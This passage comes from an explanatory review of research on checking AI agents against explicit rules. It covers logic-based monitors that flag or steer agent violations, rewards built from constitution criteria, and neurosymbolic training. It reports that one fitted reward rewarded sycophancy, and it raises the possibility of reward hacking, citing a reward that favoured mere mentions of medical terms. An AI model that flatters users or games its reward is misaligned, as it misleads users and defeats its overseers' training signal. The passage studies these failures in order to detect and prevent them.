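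In one method, a language model labels which predicates are true at each step, and a program called a monitor tracks what the formula still requires. Take the rule "don't send a patient's records until the patient consents", written ¬Send U Consent, where U means "until". As long as neither event happens, the formula stays the same. If the patient consents, the formula becomes true. If the agent sends the records first, it becomes false, and the monitor reports the step where this happened. The monitor needs only the current formula and the latest labels, so it works the same way however long consent takes.

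The researchers tested this on logs from agents that planned truck deliveries, cooked meals in a text game and carried out simple science experiments. Small language models that labelled events for the monitor matched or beat much larger models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, that judged the logs directly. The small models' labels were only 77% to 79% accurate on the truck logs and 87% to 99% accurate on the others. Giving the larger models the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their judgments, so their main difficulty seems to have been combining events over time.

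The test favours the monitor in one respect, because the researchers obtained the correct answers by running the same monitor with perfect labels. If they had mistranslated a rule into logic, the error would count against the judges but not the monitor. The judges were also models from 2025 or earlier, and much stronger models have appeared since.

In a more controlled test on made-up events, smaller models began to fail at recognising "A happens, and later B happens" when the two events were about ten steps apart. The strongest models remained accurate on this rule even at 1,000 steps, but they also became less accurate when a rule allowed 16 alternative sequences. Newer models may well handle the second rule, but the monitor makes no mistakes on either rule as long as its labels are correct.

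Alamdari and colleagues also tested whether the wording of a rule affects how well a language model judges logs against it. They wrote each of seven rules in informal English, in precise English, and in precise English with the formula added. For example, the informal "an owl never appears" became "at no time step in the trace does the animal 'owl' appear" in precise English. None of the three versions was reliably better across models and rules. They didn't test the formula on its own. Adding a formula therefore seems to help little when a language model reads the rule and judges the log itself, and the benefit of a formula comes from having a program evaluate it.

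The monitor can also act while an agent is working. The system samples possible next steps to estimate the risk of a violation, and can then have the agent reconsider or choose again. This reduced violations without a significant loss in task performance, but like a shield, it leaves the model unchanged.

### A constitution with adjustable weights

A long constitution contains far more than eight rules, and most of its contents don't fit neatly into "if … then" statements. In *From Constitutions to Control*, Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026) keep the separate yes-or-no or graded questions but combine the answers with a weighted sum instead of logic. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to turn Anthropic's constitution into 329 criteria, such as whether a response overstates its certainty, and used 89 of them in their experiments.

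Three models, with 12 to 20 billion parameters, each scored a set of candidate responses on these criteria and also ranked the same responses with guidance from the constitution. The researchers then found the weights that best reproduced each model's rankings. These weights show how much each kind of behaviour contributes, unlike the blended score in Constitutional AI.

The constitution discourages sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, but the weights fitted to Gemma's rankings mistakenly rewarded it. The weight on sycophancy was close to zero for Qwen and negative for OpenAI's GPT-OSS. The grader couldn't tell from a response alone whether agreement was sycophantic, so it compared the response with new ones to the same request with the user's opinion removed.

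The researchers replaced the weight with a penalty, selected the highest-scoring response to each prompt, and fine-tuned the models on those responses. The trained models' ratings of poems and mathematical solutions depended much less on whether the user claimed to like them. The same was true of written arguments, which the training data had not included. The hospital could use such weights to discover, for example, that its training signal rewards solemn statements about confidentiality more than it rewards leaving out the patient's diagnosis.

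Changing other weights had similarly predictable effects. Raising the weight on conservative arguments and lowering the weight on liberal ones moved the models' political answers to the right, including on topics left out of training. Raising the weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful, so changing the weights adjusts this trade-off but doesn't remove it.

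The choice of criteria can also keep a bias out of the reward. Gaebler and colleagues added gender stereotypes to preference labels about job recommendations. Models trained with ordinary reward models learned the stereotypes, but models trained with criteria-based rewards mostly did not. One criterion recorded whether a response treated men and women differently, but none recorded which group benefited, so the reward could hardly learn to favour the stereotype.

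These results don't show that the reward would withstand strong optimisation. The researchers chose from a fixed set of responses, so the models couldn't explore new ways of scoring well, and Gaebler and colleagues leave open whether reward hacking would appear if they could. The weighted sum is a reason for concern because, in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a weighted sum rewarded responses for merely mentioning medical terms. The weights also describe only the training signal, not the rule the model learned.

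### The missing direct comparison

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have trained the same model on the same rule once with a logical loss and once with a written principle. The experiment by Lyu and Rahmani comes closest. It holds the trained model, the pairs of responses and the content of the rules constant, but both sets of labels depend on a language model's reading of the text, and neither version of the training uses a logical loss.

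The gap has a practical cause. A logical loss needs the network's own probability for each predicate, which a model writing an email doesn't normally provide. An image classifier produces no text for a judge to evaluate. Yes-or-no questions, like those Calanzone and colleagues used for semantic loss, could give both methods the same task.

Two other studies compare the approaches but vary more than the form of the rules. Ye, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Predicate Learning for Semantic Safe Robot Control*, trained a network to recognise unsafe scenes in photographs of a robot, using differentiable rules such as "holding scissors close to a person is unsafe". The network classified 92% of the scenes correctly across all tasks, while the better of two vision-language models classified 55% correctly with the rules in its prompt. The researchers had not trained either vision-language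 model on the photographs. They did train an ordinary classifier on them, separately for each task and without any rules. It averaged about 91% over seven tasks, compared with 98% for the rule-trained network. Most of the gap between 92% and 55% therefore probably reflects training on the photographs rather than the form of the rules.

In the other study, *Neurosymbolic Alignment for Physiologically-Safe Clinical Language Models*, Abdullah, Cambria and Živković (2026) trained copies of the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to give medical advice. One copy learned from about 5,000 human preferences, and the other from rankings that a program computed using a large graph of medical knowledge, limits on what the body can tolerate, and known drug interactions. The second copy scored 90.8% on the main safety measure, compared with 69.5% for the first, but the same scorer was used to train it.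 Better evidence comes from a separate rule-based checker, which passed 86.4% of the second copy's answers and 65.2% of the first's, and from doctors, who found physiologically impossible statements in 5.1% of the second copy's answers and 14.1% of the first's.

The improvement is substantial, but the human preferences did not reflect the same medical rules as the program. The program's version also generated new training pairs from the current model in each round, and removing that feature alone lowered the main score by 11.5 points.
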